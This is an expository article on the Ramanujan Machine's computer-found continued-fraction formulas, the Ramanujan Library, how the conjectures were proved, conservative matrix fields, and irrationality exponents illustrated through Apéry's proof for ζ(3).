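As a rule of thumb, the group compares the number of digits matched with the number of digits in the coefficients. If the two are about equal, the match is probably a coincidence. Each extra matching digit makes a coincidence about ten times less likely. Another good test is to run PSLQ again with more digits, because it will return the same coefficients if the relation is true and different, usually larger ones if it is false.

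Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer turned the rule into a score they call return on investment. It is the number of binary digits to which the match holds, divided by the number of binary digits in the coefficients, counting one extra digit per coefficient for its sign. They set the cutoff at 2 because random inputs scored below 1.5 on average. The library stores the formula for 4/(3π − 8) rescaled as 4/(9π − 24). The coefficients 4, 9 and 24 have 3, 4 and 5 binary digits, and the three signs bring the total to 15. The match holds to 53,148 binary digits, or about 16,000 decimal digits, so the score is 3,543.

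Scores are much lower for formulas that converge slowly. One formula in the library, with the limit 6750/(874125ζ(3) − 1043992), was checked to only 226 binary digits and scores 4. Even so, its coefficients account for just 56 of those digits, and the other 170 would have to agree by luck if the identification were wrong.

Some formulas in the PNAS paper, including the slow one for ζ(3), can't practically be tested to 100 decimal digits. For these, the authors rely partly on other formulas in the same family. They put new rational values into the family's general formula and check that its predictions hold, including for members that converge faster. This is reasonable evidence for the general pattern, although a proof of the general formula would prove every member at once.

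### The Ramanujan Library

PSLQ can also look for relations between constants without a new continued fraction. To do this systematically, Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer built the Ramanujan Library, a public database of constants, continued fractions and the relations found between them. They describe it as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two points. Each point is a constant or a continued fraction, and each link is a formula.

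A continued fraction can be written in infinitely many ways, because one can rescale its entries without changing any convergent. The library avoids most of this duplication by rescaling every fraction so that all the a's equal 1. The running example for 4/π then has b(n) = n²/(4n² − 1) and begins 1 + (1/3)/(1 + (4/15)/(1 + …)).

The program multiplies a small set of constants together in every way up to a chosen degree, then gives the products to PSLQ. This lets the program find relations that contain squares or products of constants. The running time grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of products. Two constants at degree 2 make 6 products, counting the number 1, and four constants at degree 4 make 70, so the longer list takes about 18,500 times as long. To save time, the program skips any set that already contains a suitable known relation.

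The search ran for several months on a rented eight-core computer. The paper reports 118 relations. The authors recognized 43 from the literature and believed the other 75 were new. The search found eight formulas related to one of Ramanujan's, which links π and e through √(πe/2) and had seemed to be the only one of its kind. Some of the eight are infinite families. The authors proved four by transforming Ramanujan's original. The other four were unproved but equivalent, so proving one would prove them all. The library's identification tool also recognized a limit that the commercial service Wolfram Alpha had not. The limit is a combination of the two lemniscate constants, which come from the geometry of a figure-of-eight curve.

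Another result shows both how useful the method is and how hard it is to know what is new. The group had a series of continued fractions, one for each whole number k, whose limits it could not identify. Call the limit A for k = 2 and B for k = 5. The search found that

```
ln 2 = 1/A − 2/(5B)
```

which connects two unknown limits to a known constant. The authors later conjectured a rule for every k, by which 1/A is ln 3 and 2/(5B) is ln(3/2). The difference is indeed ln 2. However, the rule is classical. It is the continued fraction for the inverse hyperbolic tangent, evaluated at 1/k, and a close relative of the arctangent fraction behind the running example. The library marks the relation between A, B and ln 2 as new, along with the rule's case k = 3, whose limit is 2/(3 ln 2). The count of 75 therefore includes at least a few old results.

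The code and database are open to anyone, and in 2026 the Ramanujan Machine's website still listed the library among the group's results. The 2024 paper describes ongoing work to adapt the search to run on volunteers' computers through BOINC. It also describes the need for a way to add promising constants automatically, since the search can only relate constants that someone has put in.

### From a match to a proof

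Many proofs show that a continued fraction is a familiar series rewritten. For example, when a(n) = 2n² + 2n + 1 and b(n) = −n⁴, the first convergents are 1, 4/5 and 36/49. Their reciprocals are 1, 5/4 and 49/36, which are the first partial sums of 1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + …. Euler's method for turning sums into continued fractions explains why this pattern continues. The series converges to ζ(2), so the continued fraction converges to 1/ζ(2).

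Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer proved 47 formulas by running Euler's method backwards. For each one, they found a series whose partial sums match the convergents, rewrote it as a hypergeometric series, and looked up its value among known identities. In a hypergeometric series, the ratio of each term to the one before is a fixed quotient of polynomials in the term's index, n. Mathematicians have studied these series for centuries, so the tables of identities are extensive.

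Another approach is to solve the recurrence for the convergents. This works well for a formula for e that the machine found:

```
e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …))))
```

Here a(n) = n + 3 and b(n) = −n, so the denominators obey q(n) = (n+3)·q(n−1) − n·q(n−2). The first five are 1, 4, 18, 96 and 600. These equal 1·1!, 2·2!, 3·3!, 4·4! and 5·5!, which suggests that q(n) = (n+1)·(n+1)!. Putting this guess into the right-hand side of the recurrence gives

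```
(n+3)·n·n! − n·(n−1)·(n−1)! = n!·(n² + 2n + 1) = (n+1)·(n+1)!
```

so the guess is correct for every n.

The determinant formula then gives the gap between neighbouring convergents. Each step matrix has determinant −b(n) = n, and the product of the first n of these is n!. Because the product is positive, the convergents decrease, and the nth step lowers the value by

```
n!/(q(n−1)·q(n)) = 1/(n·(n+1)·(n+1)!)
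```

It remains to add up all the steps. A little algebra splits each one into three parts:

```
1/(n·(n+1)·(n+1)!) = 1/(n·n!) − 1/((n+1)·(n+1)!) − 1/(n+1)!
```

In the sum over n from 1 to infinity, the second part of each step cancels the first part of the next, leaving only the initial 1. The third parts add up to 1/2! + 1/3! + …, which is e − 2, so the total fall is 1 − (e − 2) = 3 − e. The fraction starts at 3, so its limit is e.

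The same sums show that the nth convergent of the machine's formula is the ordinary series for e, up to and including the term 1/(n+1)!, plus a small correction of 1/((n+1)·(n+1)!).

The formula for q(n) was easy to guess, but a computer can find such formulas without guessing. The ratio q(n)/q(n−1) is (n+1)²/n, a quotient of polynomials, and Petkovšek's algorithm finds every solution of a recurrence whose consecutive terms have a ratio of this kind. If such a solution exists, the limit can be written as a series, as it was for e. Yamamoto (2024), in *Proof and generalization of conjectures of Ramanujan Machine*, proved seven conjectures in this way.

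Yamamoto, who was at a high school in Tokyo, proved 31 more conjectures by a different method. He used the numbers from the recurrence as the coefficients of a power series, which turns the recurrence into a differential equation. A change of variable made the equation simple enough to solve. The result is a theorem with three free parameters that includes all 31 conjectures, for π², ln 2 and Catalan's constant, as special cases. Setting all three parameters to zero gives the PNAS paper's formula for 1/(2G).

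Software can also produce the proofs. Dougherty-Bliss and Zeilberger (2020) worked with symbolic expressions instead of decimals, so their program discovered formulas and proved them at the same time. They covered some of the group's first conjectures and extended them to infinite families. Brier, Naccache and Yifrach-Stav (2022) did not go through the whole list of conjectures, but they concluded in *A Note on the Ramanujan Machine* that a computer could explain or prove several of them "with virtually no effort".

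### Which conjectures have been settled

These counts can't be added together, because different authors worked from different lists and may have proved some of the same formulas. The group's records are out of date. The Ramanujan Machine's results page lists as unproved most of its conjectures for π² and Catalan's constant, and all of those that mix zeta values. But Yamamoto's theorem covers many of the conjectures for π² and Catalan's constant, and the PNAS paper's appendix proves a general family that includes mixed zeta values.

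Several discoveries turned out to be known already. In March 2021, John Dalbec and Shahar Gottlieb found a continued fraction that gains about three quarters of a digit per term. A month later the group found an equivalent one in the appendix of a textbook by Lisa Lorentzen and Haakon Waadeland, according to the Ramanujan Machine's page of community results. In *Some well-known results*, a volunteer named Rohan traced one of the conjectures for e to a continued fraction on another mathematician's website. Elimelech and colleagues note that Dzmitry Badziahin had recently published their formula for the cube root of 4.

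No published conjecture appears to have turned out false. This is unsurprising, since most formulas matched to far more digits than chance would explain. The greater risk for the project has been that a formula is already known or can be proved in a few lines.

Volunteers contributed to the theory as well as the computing. Wolfgang Berndt, who later became a co-author of the PNAS paper, worked with Elimelech on an infinite family related to ζ(3). BOINC volunteers' computers found many formulas for the fourth-order polylogarithm, a function that generalizes the logarithm, and the team extended them to a family for every order and proved it. The Ramanujan Machine also invites the public to submit proofs online, and has received proofs by recurrence, requests for help and some speculation about the nature of π and e.

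The Ramanujan Machine Group (2026) chose complicated formulas for the ten problems in *The Ramanujan Challenge for AI* because AI "can immediately prove most simple forms". The first problem is to prove that the continued fraction with a(n) = −220n³ − 484n² − 301n − 42 and b(n) = 4n²(2n+1)²(5n−4)(5n+6) converges to 6/(3 − π). Checking this numerically takes moments. The first two convergents are −42 and about −42.378, already close to the target of about −42.375.

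The organizers had unpublished proofs or computer derivations for eight of the problems. The other two were open, including an integral built from a knot polynomial that seems to equal 4π²/85. The Ramanujan Machine (2026) gave priority to proofs in a checker such as Lean, followed by derivations in established computer algebra software that showed every symbolic step. Proofs written only for human readers came last, because they take the most work to check. The group accepted a computer algebra derivation as sufficient for the challenge, but not as a replacement for the standards of a published proof.

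## Building one structure from many formulas

Physicists call a force field conservative if moving an object between two points takes the same amount of work along every path. For example, a stone carried up a hill gains the same gravitational potential energy on a steep track as on a gentle one, because only the difference in height matters. Elimelech and colleagues found a similar property in a grid of matrices they had built from formulas for ζ(3), and they named the grid a conservative matrix field.

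### The condition on the grid

A continued fraction corresponds to a walk along a line, with one matrix for each step. A matrix field extends this walk to a grid of points (x, y). M_X(x,y) is the matrix for the step right from (x, y), and M_Y(x,y) is the matrix for the step up. Their entries are polynomials in x and y. Multiplying the matrices along a path, in order, gives one matrix for the whole path.

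There are two short ways to cross a square of the grid from its bottom left corner to its top right: right and then up, or up and then right. The grid is a conservative matrix field if the products for these two ways are equal on every square:

```
right, then up:   M_X(x,y) · M_Y(x+1,y)
up, then right:   M_Y(x,y) · M_X(x,y+1)
```

This condition differs from the usual statement that two matrices commute, because each matrix depends on the point where its step begins.

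The condition on single squares also ensures that longer paths between the same endpoints have the same product. A path of steps right and up can be written as a string of R's and U's. For example, RRUU goes from (0,0) to (2,2). Replacing a neighbouring RU with UR moves the path across one square and leaves the product unchanged, so RRUU, RURU, URRU, URUR and UURR all have the same product. Any two such paths between the same endpoints have the same number of R's and the same number of U's, so enough swaps will turn one into the other. A step left or down uses an inverse matrix, which exists only if the determinant is not zero, so the definition applies to a region where no determinant is zero.

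After choosing a starting point, one can assign each grid point a matrix V(x,y), the product of the matrices along any path from the start to that point. The authors call V the matrix potential. It corresponds to the hill's height in the stone example.

### A field for e

One of the smallest fields in the paper produces formulas for e:

```
M_X(x,y) = [ 0      x+1    ]      M_Y(x,y) = [ −1      x+1    ]
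           [ 1   −(x+y+1)  ]                 [  1   −(x+y+2)  ]
```

At the point (0,0), the two ways round the square are:

```
right, then up:   [ 0   1 ]   [ −1   2 ]   [  1  −3 ]
                  [ 1  −1 ] · [  1  −3 ] = [ −2   5 ]

up, then right:   [ −1   1 ]   [ 0   1 ]   [  1  −3 ]
                  [  1  −2 ] · [ 1  −2 ] = [ −2   5 ]
```

Multiplying out the general matrices confirms that the products agree at every other point as well.

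The ratio of the top entry to the bottom entry in V's right-hand column gives an approximation. Here that ratio approaches −1/(e − 1), so 1 minus its reciprocal approaches e. At (1,1) the ratio is −3/5, which gives e ≈ 1 + 5/3 ≈ 2.667.

Now walk right from (0,0) and never go up. The matrices along the row y = 0 have the shape of continued fraction steps, and the result is a classical formula:

```
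e − 1 = 1 + 2/(2 + 3/(3 + 4/(4 + …)))
```

Walking straight up gives a different formula. The matrices in the column x = 0 have −1 in the top left corner instead of 0, so they are not continued fraction steps as they stand. But the right-hand column of V still follows a simple rule. Ignoring signs, its top entries are 1, 4, 18, 96, 600 and its bottom entries are 2, 7, 31, 165, 1031. Both sequences satisfy

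```
u(n) = (n+3)·u(n−1) − n·u(n−2)
```

This is the recurrence behind the Ramanujan Machine's formula e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − …)), whose convergents have the same denominators, 1, 4, 18, 96, 600. A classical formula and a machine-made one therefore lie along two sides of the same grid.

A path that alternates between right and up gives a third set of approximations:

| Steps | Right only | Up only | Right and up in turn |
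|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.000000 | 2.750000 | 2.666667 |
| 4 | 2.727273 | 2.718750 | 2.718750 |
| 6 | 2.718447 | 2.718287 | 2.718280 |

The true value of e is 2.718282 to six decimal places. After six steps, the alternating path gives 1264/465 in lowest terms. The upward path gives 11743/4320, which is less accurate even though its denominator is nine times as large. Such differences between paths make fields useful for irrationality tests.

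### Why every direction gives e

Path independence alone doesn't explain why these walks share a limit. A walk to the right and a walk upwards end at different points, so the condition never compares them. There are fields where the limits differ. Weinbaum, Leibtag and colleagues (2025), in *On Conservative Matrix Fields*, include matrices with constant entries that commute in the ordinary sense. Here is a small pair of that kind:

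```
M_X = [ 3  −1 ]      M_Y = [  0  1 ]
      [ 2   0 ]            [ −2  3 ]
```

Both products are twice the identity matrix, so the condition holds everywhere. But the ratio in the right-hand column tends to 1 on a walk to the right and to 1/2 on a walk up.

In the field for e, an integral forces all the limits to agree. At every point with x and y at least 0, the right-hand column of V satisfies

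```
(e − 1)·top + bottom = ± ∫ t^(x+1) · (1−t)^y · e^t dt,   from t = 0 to 1
```

The right side is the area under a curve, up to sign. At (1,1), for example, the left side is −3(e − 1) + 5 = 8 − 3e, or about −0.155. As x or y grows, the curve sinks towards zero across the whole interval, so the area also shrinks towards zero. The top and bottom entries are whole numbers, so −bottom/top must approach e − 1. Any path to infinity, straight or crooked, gives the same limit as long as it stays in this part of the grid.

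The matrices also come from the integral. Multiplying the curve by (1 − t) gives the area at (x, y) minus the area at (x+1, y), which is a rule for moving up. Integration by parts relates three consecutive areas, which is a rule for moving right. M_Y and M_X are these two rules written as matrices. Path independence is expected, because the area at a grid point depends only on x and y, not on the route.

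Elimelech and colleagues first noticed the common limit through numerical experiments, and called it remarkable that the property recurred in one matrix field after another. David, one of the co-authors, had already proved it for ζ(3) in a companion paper, *The conservative matrix field* (2023). *New Directions in Irrationality* later gave general conditions under which different directions lead to the same constant.

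### How the group found it

The first field came from a family of formulas for ζ(3) in the output of the distributed search. All of them have b(n) = −n⁶, and their a(n) follow a pattern with one free parameter, α:

```
a(n) = n³ + (n+1)³ + 2α(α−1)·(2n+1)
```

| α | a(n) | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n³ + (n+1)³ | 1/ζ(3) |
| 2 | n³ + (n+1)³ + 4(2n+1) | 1/(ζ(3) − 1) |
| 3 | n³ + (n+1)³ + 12(2n+1) | 1/(ζ(3) − 9/8) |

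Each limit is the reciprocal of the sum 1/1³ + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … with its first α − 1 terms removed. The researchers solved each formula for ζ(3), which turned each row into a sequence of fractions approaching the same number. They took the first fraction from the first row, the second from the second row, and so on down the diagonal. This diagonal sequence converged faster than any of the rows, and it was the one Apéry had used in 1978.

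David's paper explains why moving up through the rows helps. The first row consists of the partial sums of the series. The sum of the first nine terms has an error of about 0.0055, but adding 1/(2·10²) as an estimate of the missing tail cuts the error to about 0.0005. Each higher row improves on the one below in a similar way. No single row converges fast enough to prove irrationality, but the corrections keep getting better along a path that keeps moving up.

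To describe this climb with matrices, the team relabelled n and α as x and y. The continued fractions supplied M_X. They then needed a matrix for the step from one row to the next. Nothing guaranteed that its entries would be polynomials, but they were:

```
M_Y(x,y) = [ −(x−y)(x²−xy+y²)         −x⁶        ]
           [         1          (x+y)(x²+xy+y²)  ]
```

At (1,1), both paths around the square give the matrix with top row (−1, −21) and bottom row (6, 125).

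Elimelech and colleagues write that the insight behind the discovery "resulted exclusively from having the large dataset" of formulas. David, whose paper appeared five months before theirs, says the structure emerged from attempts to prove the computer's conjectures and to understand Apéry's proof. The accounts are compatible, but David gives more weight to existing human mathematics. The team realized the grid was worth studying when they recognized Apéry's famous sequence on its diagonal.

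The computers produced a list of continued fractions and their probable limits. People then sorted the list into families, worked out the general formula for each family, arranged the formulas in a grid and looked for the second matrix. According to the paper, the team manually generalized one group of formulas, which mix several zeta values, from examples the volunteers' machines had found. The paper's discussion section lists an automated way to get from formulas to families and fields among the things still needed.

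### Making more fields

The team built fields for e, π and ζ(2) from families in the same way. Studying these led to a method that needs no search data. It starts from two functions, f(x,y) and f̄(x,y), and sets

```
M_X(x,y) = [ 0   b(x)   ]      M_Y(x,y) = [ f̄(x,y)   b(x)   ]
           [ 1  a(x,y)  ]                 [   1     f(x,y)  ]

a(x,y) = f(x,y) − f̄(x+1,y)
b(x)   = f(x,0)·f̄(x,0) − f(0,0)·f̄(0,0)
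```

The result is a conservative matrix field if the functions meet two requirements. One is a linear equation:

```
f(x,y) − f(x+1,y−1) = f̄(x+1,y) − f̄(x,y−1)
```

The other condition is that the product of f and f̄ is a function of x alone plus a function of y alone.

For polynomials of degree 1, these are easy to satisfy. Any four numbers will do in

```
f(x,y) = c₀ + c₁(x+y)        f̄(x,y) = c₂ + c₃(x−y)
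```

The linear equation holds because both sides are zero. The product splits because (x+y)(x−y) = x² − y², with no term in xy. Choosing (0, −1, −1, 0) for the c's gives the field for e, with the origin shifted by one step in each direction. The authors also found that (0, k, 0, m) gives ln((k+m)/k), so (0, 1, 0, 1) is a field for ln 2. Similar choices give powers of e and roots of rational numbers. The authors tested these general rules numerically along the diagonal.

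Degree 2 has another family with four free numbers, which includes the field for ζ(2). At degree 3 the authors solved only a special case, which produced three families, one of them containing the field for ζ(3). They had no field for ζ(5), although they had collected many formulas for it.

A person still has to choose the form of f and f̄, and computer algebra software then solves the equations. According to the Ramanujan Machine website, this becomes impractical as the degree grows. The site proposes instead treating every coefficient in the two matrices as an unknown. A program would adjust the unknowns to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the condition, round them to simple fractions, and check the rounded version exactly. Unlike a digit match, a successful check would prove that the field is valid. The site invites volunteers to write the program.

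Grids can also have more than two dimensions, with one matrix per direction and the same condition for every pair of matrices. The paper gives a four-dimensional field for ζ(2). One of its axes contains formulas that mix several zeta values. The volunteers' computers had found these formulas separately.

### What it means for two constants to be linked

If a walk starts a whole number of steps away from the usual starting point, every product along it is multiplied on the left by one fixed matrix, the matrix for the path between the two starting points. If that matrix has rows (A, B) and (C, D), a limit L becomes (A·L + B)/(C·L + D). The paper treats limits related in this way as formulas for the same constant.

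The matrices are also defined at fractional points such as (1, 1/2), which whole steps from (1, 1) cannot reach. A walk that starts there usually leads to a different constant. Two constants are linked, in the paper's sense, if they come from the same matrices with starting points that differ by a fraction of a step.

The link between ζ(2) and Catalan's constant, G, shows this most clearly. The rows of the ζ(2) field come from continued fractions with b(n) = −n⁴ and

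```
a(n) = n² + (n+1)² + α(α−1)
```

Their limit is 1/(2S), where S depends on α:

```
S = 1/α² − 1/(α+1)² + 1/(α+2)² − …
```

For α = 1, S is 1 − 1/4 + 1/9 − …, which equals ζ(2)/2, so the limit is 1/ζ(2). Increasing α to 2 only removes the first term and reverses the remaining signs, so the limit is 1/(2 − ζ(2)). But for α = 1/2, S is 4 − 4/9 + 4/25 − …, which equals 4G, so the limit is 1/(8G).

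This is a relation between recurrences. It does not express G in terms of ζ(2), and the irrationality of ζ(2) doesn't settle whether G is irrational. The form of the formulas does carry over. The paper points out that its four-dimensional field for ζ(2) immediately gives a similar one for G.

In the ζ(3) field, a shift by a third of a step gives a mixture of constants:

```
1/(1/3)³ + 1/(4/3)³ + 1/(7/3)³ + … = 13ζ(3) + 2π³/(3√3)
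```

The paper describes this as a connection between ζ(3) and π³, although only their combination appears as a limit, not π³ on its own.

The two versions of the preprint differ on how a half-step shift changes π. In the first version, which the website Fermat's Library reproduces with notes, a half-step along either axis turns π into ln 2. In the revised version, a half-step along the y axis turns π into √2. A calculation supports the revision. In the field for π, M_X has b(x) = −x(2x+1) and a(x,y) = 3x + y + 2. The row y = 1 has the limit 2/(4 − π), and the row y = 1/2 has the limit 1 + 1/√2.

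The revised version gets ln 2 by replacing x with x/2 and walking to the right. In the row y = 0, after clearing fractions, this gives

```
1/(1 − ln 2) = 4 − 4/(7 − 12/(10 − 24/(13 − …)))
```

The formula is correct, but replacing x with x/2 in both matrices breaks the conservative condition, so the substitution doesn't place π and ln 2 on one grid. The construction from f and f̄ connects them more closely. The field for π has coefficients (c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃) = (1, 2, 0, −1). Changing c₀ from 1 to 0 gives a field for ln 2, whose row y = 1 has the limit 1/ln 2. The authors interpret a change in c₀ as a shift measured in units of c₁, so this change is a shift of half a unit.

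The Gompertz constant comes from another region of the field for e. The determinant of M_Y(x,y) is y + 1, which is zero when y = −1. Stepping down from row y = 0 to row y = −1 would require the inverse of the matrix at y = −1, which doesn't exist. The lower part of the grid is therefore cut off from the part where every walk leads to e.

The left-hand column of V gives the fractions 1/1, 3/4, 14/20 and 85/124 along a path that starts at (0, −1) and goes right and down in turn. Adding 1 to each produces 2, 7/4, 34/20 and 209/124. These are the first convergents of the continued fraction with a(n) = 2n + 2 and b(n) = −n², whose limit is 1 divided by the Gompertz constant. Both e and the Gompertz constant can be obtained from areas under the curve t^(x+1)·(1−t)^y·e^t. The area from 0 to 1 leads to e, and the area from minus infinity to 0 is the Gompertz constant when x and y are both −1.

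These links are the "intrinsic order" in the paper's title. Elimelech and colleagues put constants that share a field on the same level, and rank the levels by the complexity of the polynomials. On this scale e, π, ln 2 and √2 belong to degree 1, ζ(2) and Catalan's constant to degree 2, and ζ(3) to degree 3. The ranking reflects the fields found so far, and the paper doesn't prove that ζ(3) lacks a simpler one. It also leaves open whether each constant has a unique field, though the authors hypothesize that a single field contains every continued fraction for a given constant. The best evidence since then is for π. Scientific American reports that one field covers hundreds of published π formulas.

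### Earlier versions of the idea

Elimelech and colleagues call the field "a previously unknown mathematical structure" in their published abstract, but its central condition is much older. Bill Gosper, an American mathematician and programmer, used it in the 1970s to speed up the calculation of series. On his website, Gosper dates his "path invariant matrix method" to his time at Stanford University, between 1974 and 1977. In a message to the math-fun mailing list, signed with his initials, rwg, he named his 1990 paper *Strip Mining in the Abandoned Orefields of Nineteenth Century Mathematics* as the reference for the method.

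Gosper also compared directions in another message to the list, *direction of fastest convergence*. He combined one step along each of three axes to get a series for π²/6 that gains 6 binary digits, or nearly two decimal digits, per term. The sum of three terms is accurate to about four millionths. The 2023 preprint doesn't cite him, but *New Directions in Irrationality*, from the same group three years later, calls his work pioneering and credits it with early instances of these structures.

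The preprint does acknowledge another predecessor, the Wilf–Zeilberger pair, a standard tool for proving identities between sums. Such a pair assigns a number to each step right and another to each step up, so that the total along a path depends only on its endpoints. Matrices can imitate this addition:

```
[ 1  s ]   [ 1  t ]   [ 1  s+t ]
[ 0  1 ] · [ 0  1 ] = [ 0   1  ]
```

If every matrix in a field has this form, the conservative condition becomes the defining equation of a Wilf–Zeilberger pair. In a general matrix field, the other entries can vary too.

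A third source is the theory of hypergeometric functions, which include the integral behind the field for e. Mathematicians have known since Gauss that changing the parameters of such a function by whole numbers gives functions related by simple linear equations. In matrix form, these relations are called "contiguity matrices", which Weinbaum and colleagues list as an existing term for a matrix field, along with "discrete flat connection" and "path-invariant matrix system".

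Their paper connects fields to the wider class of D-finite functions. A function is D-finite if all its shifted versions are combinations of a fixed, finite number of them, with coefficients that are quotients of polynomials. The example for e needs only two, so its matrices are 2×2. Functions that need more have larger matrices. This connection largely explains the polynomial M_Y that surprised the team in 2023. If the formulas in a family come from one D-finite function of two variables, each direction has a matrix with rational entries, and path independence follows.

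Gosper and others in the hypergeometric tradition derived the matrices from functions or series they already understood, whereas Elimelech and colleagues in the Technion group reconstructed the grid from unexplained continued fractions. They also studied the field itself, asking which constants share one and whether it contains every formula for a constant. When one direction in a field has factorial reduction, they found that the others appear to have it too, though they had no proof. Others can now use the framework without search data. In October 2026, *An Infinite Family of Apéry-like Recurrences for Euler's Constant* applied it to Euler's constant, 0.57721…, which the 2023 paper also lists among the constants not known to be irrational.

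## Testing whether a constant is irrational

Each direction in a matrix field gives its own sequence of fractions approximating the same constant, and a good enough sequence proves that the constant is irrational. Apéry's sequence proved that ζ(3) is irrational, and Elimelech and colleagues looked for other such sequences by comparing directions.

### The exponent δ

Suppose that infinitely many different fractions p/q satisfy

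```
|L − p/q| < 1/q^(1+δ)
```

for one fixed δ greater than zero. Then L is irrational. To see why, suppose instead that L = a/b. Any other fraction p/q lies at least 1/(bq) away from L, so 1/(bq) must be smaller than 1/q^(1+δ), which means that q^δ is smaller than b. Only finitely many denominators q are that small, and only finitely many fractions near L have those denominators. This contradicts the assumption that there are infinitely many.

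No finite list of fractions that pass the test is enough to prove that a constant is irrational. For 3/10, b is 10, and if δ is 0.08, the inequality q^δ < b allows denominators up to about 3 trillion, so even a number this simple could have many fractions that pass.

For a given sequence, δ is the limit of

```
−1 − ln(error)/ln(q)
```

where q is the denominator after all common factors have been cancelled. If the error shrinks like e^(−gn) and the denominator grows like e^(hn), then δ = g/h − 1. It is positive exactly when the error shrinks faster than the denominator grows.

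Cutting off the decimals of π after n digits gives a denominator of 10^n and an error of about 1/10^n, so δ is about 0. The convergents of a simple continued fraction do much better, with a δ of at least 1 for every irrational number. But they don't help to prove irrationality, because one would first have to show that the continued fraction never ends, and for a constant like ζ(3) nobody knows a pattern in it. A negative δ doesn't show whether a sequence's limit is rational, because the sequence may just be a poor choice.

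A positive δ also limits how closely any other fractions can approach L. Number theorists express this limit as the irrationality measure μ. For any exponent m above μ, only finitely many fractions come within 1/q^m of L. The measure is at least 2 for every irrational number, and a sequence with exponent δ shows that μ is at most 1 + 1/δ. (Elimelech and colleagues use the name "irrationality measure" for δ itself.)

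### Apéry's proof for ζ(3)

Multiplied out, the entries of Apéry's continued fraction for 6/ζ(3) are a(n) = 34n³ + 51n² + 27n + 5 and b(n) = −n⁶. The numerators of the convergents are 5, 584, 312120 and so on. These equal 5·1!³, 73·2!³ and 1445·3!³, which is factorial reduction in a very clean form. Dividing out the cubed factorials turns the recurrence into

```
(n+1)³·u(n+1) = (34n³ + 51n² + 27n + 5)·u(n) − n³·u(n−1)
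```

Apéry used two solutions, A and B. A starts with A(0) = 1 and A(1) = 5, and B starts with B(0) = 0 and B(1) = 6. The ratio B(n)/A(n) approaches ζ(3).

| n | A(n) | B(n) | B(n)/A(n) in lowest terms | Error | −1 − ln(error)/ln(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 6/5 | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.84 |
| 2 | 73 | 351/4 | 351/292 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1445 | 62531/36 | 62531/52020 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.85 |
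| 4 | 33001 | 11424695/288 | 11424695/9504288 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.68 |

The proof needs three facts about these numbers.

First, every A(n) is a whole number. This is surprising, because each step of the recurrence divides by (n+1)³. The explanation is a formula that involves no division. A(n) is the sum, over k from 0 to n, of the squares of two binomial coefficients multiplied together:

```
A(n) = Σ C(n,k)² · C(n+k,k)²
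```

For n = 2 this gives 1 + 36 + 36 = 73.

Second, B(n) is a fraction whose denominator always divides 2·d(n)³, where d(n) is the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, n. Multiplying B(n) by 2·d(n)³ therefore gives a whole number. By the prime number theorem, d(n) grows roughly like e^n, so d(n)³ grows by a factor of about e³, or 20.1, per step.

Third, the error is positive and very small. The determinant formula for neighbouring convergents gives

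```
B(n)/A(n) − B(n−1)/A(n−1) = 6/(n³·A(n)·A(n−1))
```

All these gaps are positive, so the fractions keep rising towards ζ(3) and never reach it. For large n, A(n) grows by a factor of 17 + 12√2, or about 34.0, at each step. The error therefore shrinks by a factor of about 1,154, the square of that number, and the difference A(n)·ζ(3) − B(n) shrinks by a factor of about 34.0.

Multiplying that difference by 2·d(n)³ gives q·ζ(3) − p, where p and q are whole numbers. This quantity stays positive but changes by a factor of about 20.1/34.0 = 0.59 per step, so it tends to zero. If ζ(3) equaled a fraction a/b, with a and b positive whole numbers, then b·(q·ζ(3) − p) would be a positive whole number for every n, yet it would eventually fall below 1. That is impossible, so ζ(3) is irrational.

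The same figures give δ ≈ 0.08, since the denominator q grows by a factor of about 34.0 × 20.1, or 682, per step, and ln 1154/ln 682 is 1.0805. The much larger values in the table come from the first few steps and fall slowly towards this limit. The margin is narrow enough that the proof would have failed if the denominators had needed d(n)⁴ instead of d(n)³, which would have contributed a factor of about 54.6 per step.

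When Apéry announced the result, someone reportedly asked where the formulas came from. According to *New Directions in Irrationality*, Apéry replied that they "grow in my garden".

### Why fast convergence is not enough

Skipping terms makes any convergent sequence converge faster. Keeping only every tenth convergent of the running example for 4/π makes the error shrink by a factor of about 45 million per step instead of 5.83. But the denominators also grow by ten steps' worth at a time, so δ stays the same.

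The running example doesn't prove irrationality. At n = 20 its error is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ and its reduced denominator is about 4.2 × 10¹⁴, which gives an estimated δ of about 0.08. By n = 100 the error is about 10⁻⁷⁷, but the denominator has roughly 90 digits and the estimate has dropped to about −0.15, so stopping at n = 20 would have given the wrong sign.

A close relative succeeds. The continued fraction with a(n) = 3(2n + 1) and b(n) = −n² has the limit 2/ln 2:

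```
2/ln 2 = 3 − 1/(9 − 4/(15 − 9/(21 − …)))
```

Its error shrinks by a factor of about 34.0 per step. The reduced denominator grows by a factor of about 15.8 per step, which is the product of 5.83 from the recurrence and e from the least common multiple. That gives δ = ln 34.0/ln 15.8 − 1 ≈ 0.28, much larger than Apéry's margin for ζ(3).

### Comparing directions in a matrix field

Elimelech and colleagues divided the matrix V(x,y) at each grid point by the greatest common divisor of its four entries, then calculated δ from the resulting fraction and its error. They mapped δ over the grid, colouring positive values red. Any path to infinity that stays well inside the red region gives a sequence that can prove irrationality.

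In the field for ζ(3), the error of the partial sums along the bottom row shrinks only like 1/(2n²), while their denominators grow exponentially. This gives δ = −1, the worst possible value for a convergent sequence. δ is largest along Apéry's diagonal, x = y.

The matrices explain the value on the diagonal. One diagonal step is a step right followed by a step up. For large n, apart from a common factor, the product of the two matrices approaches

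```
[ −1  −6 ]
[  6  35 ]
```

An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number by which the matrix stretches some vector without turning it. The eigenvalues here are 17 + 12√2 and 17 − 12√2, and their ratio is about 1,154, the factor by which Apéry's error shrinks. If s is the factor by which the reduced entries grow per step, the paper's general formula is

```
1 + δ = ln|e_max/e_min| / ln s
```

where e_max and e_min are the larger and smaller eigenvalues. The eigenvalues come from algebra, but the authors measured s numerically and found ln s ≈ 6.5. A proof needs a guaranteed limit on the denominators, which for ζ(3) is in David's companion paper.

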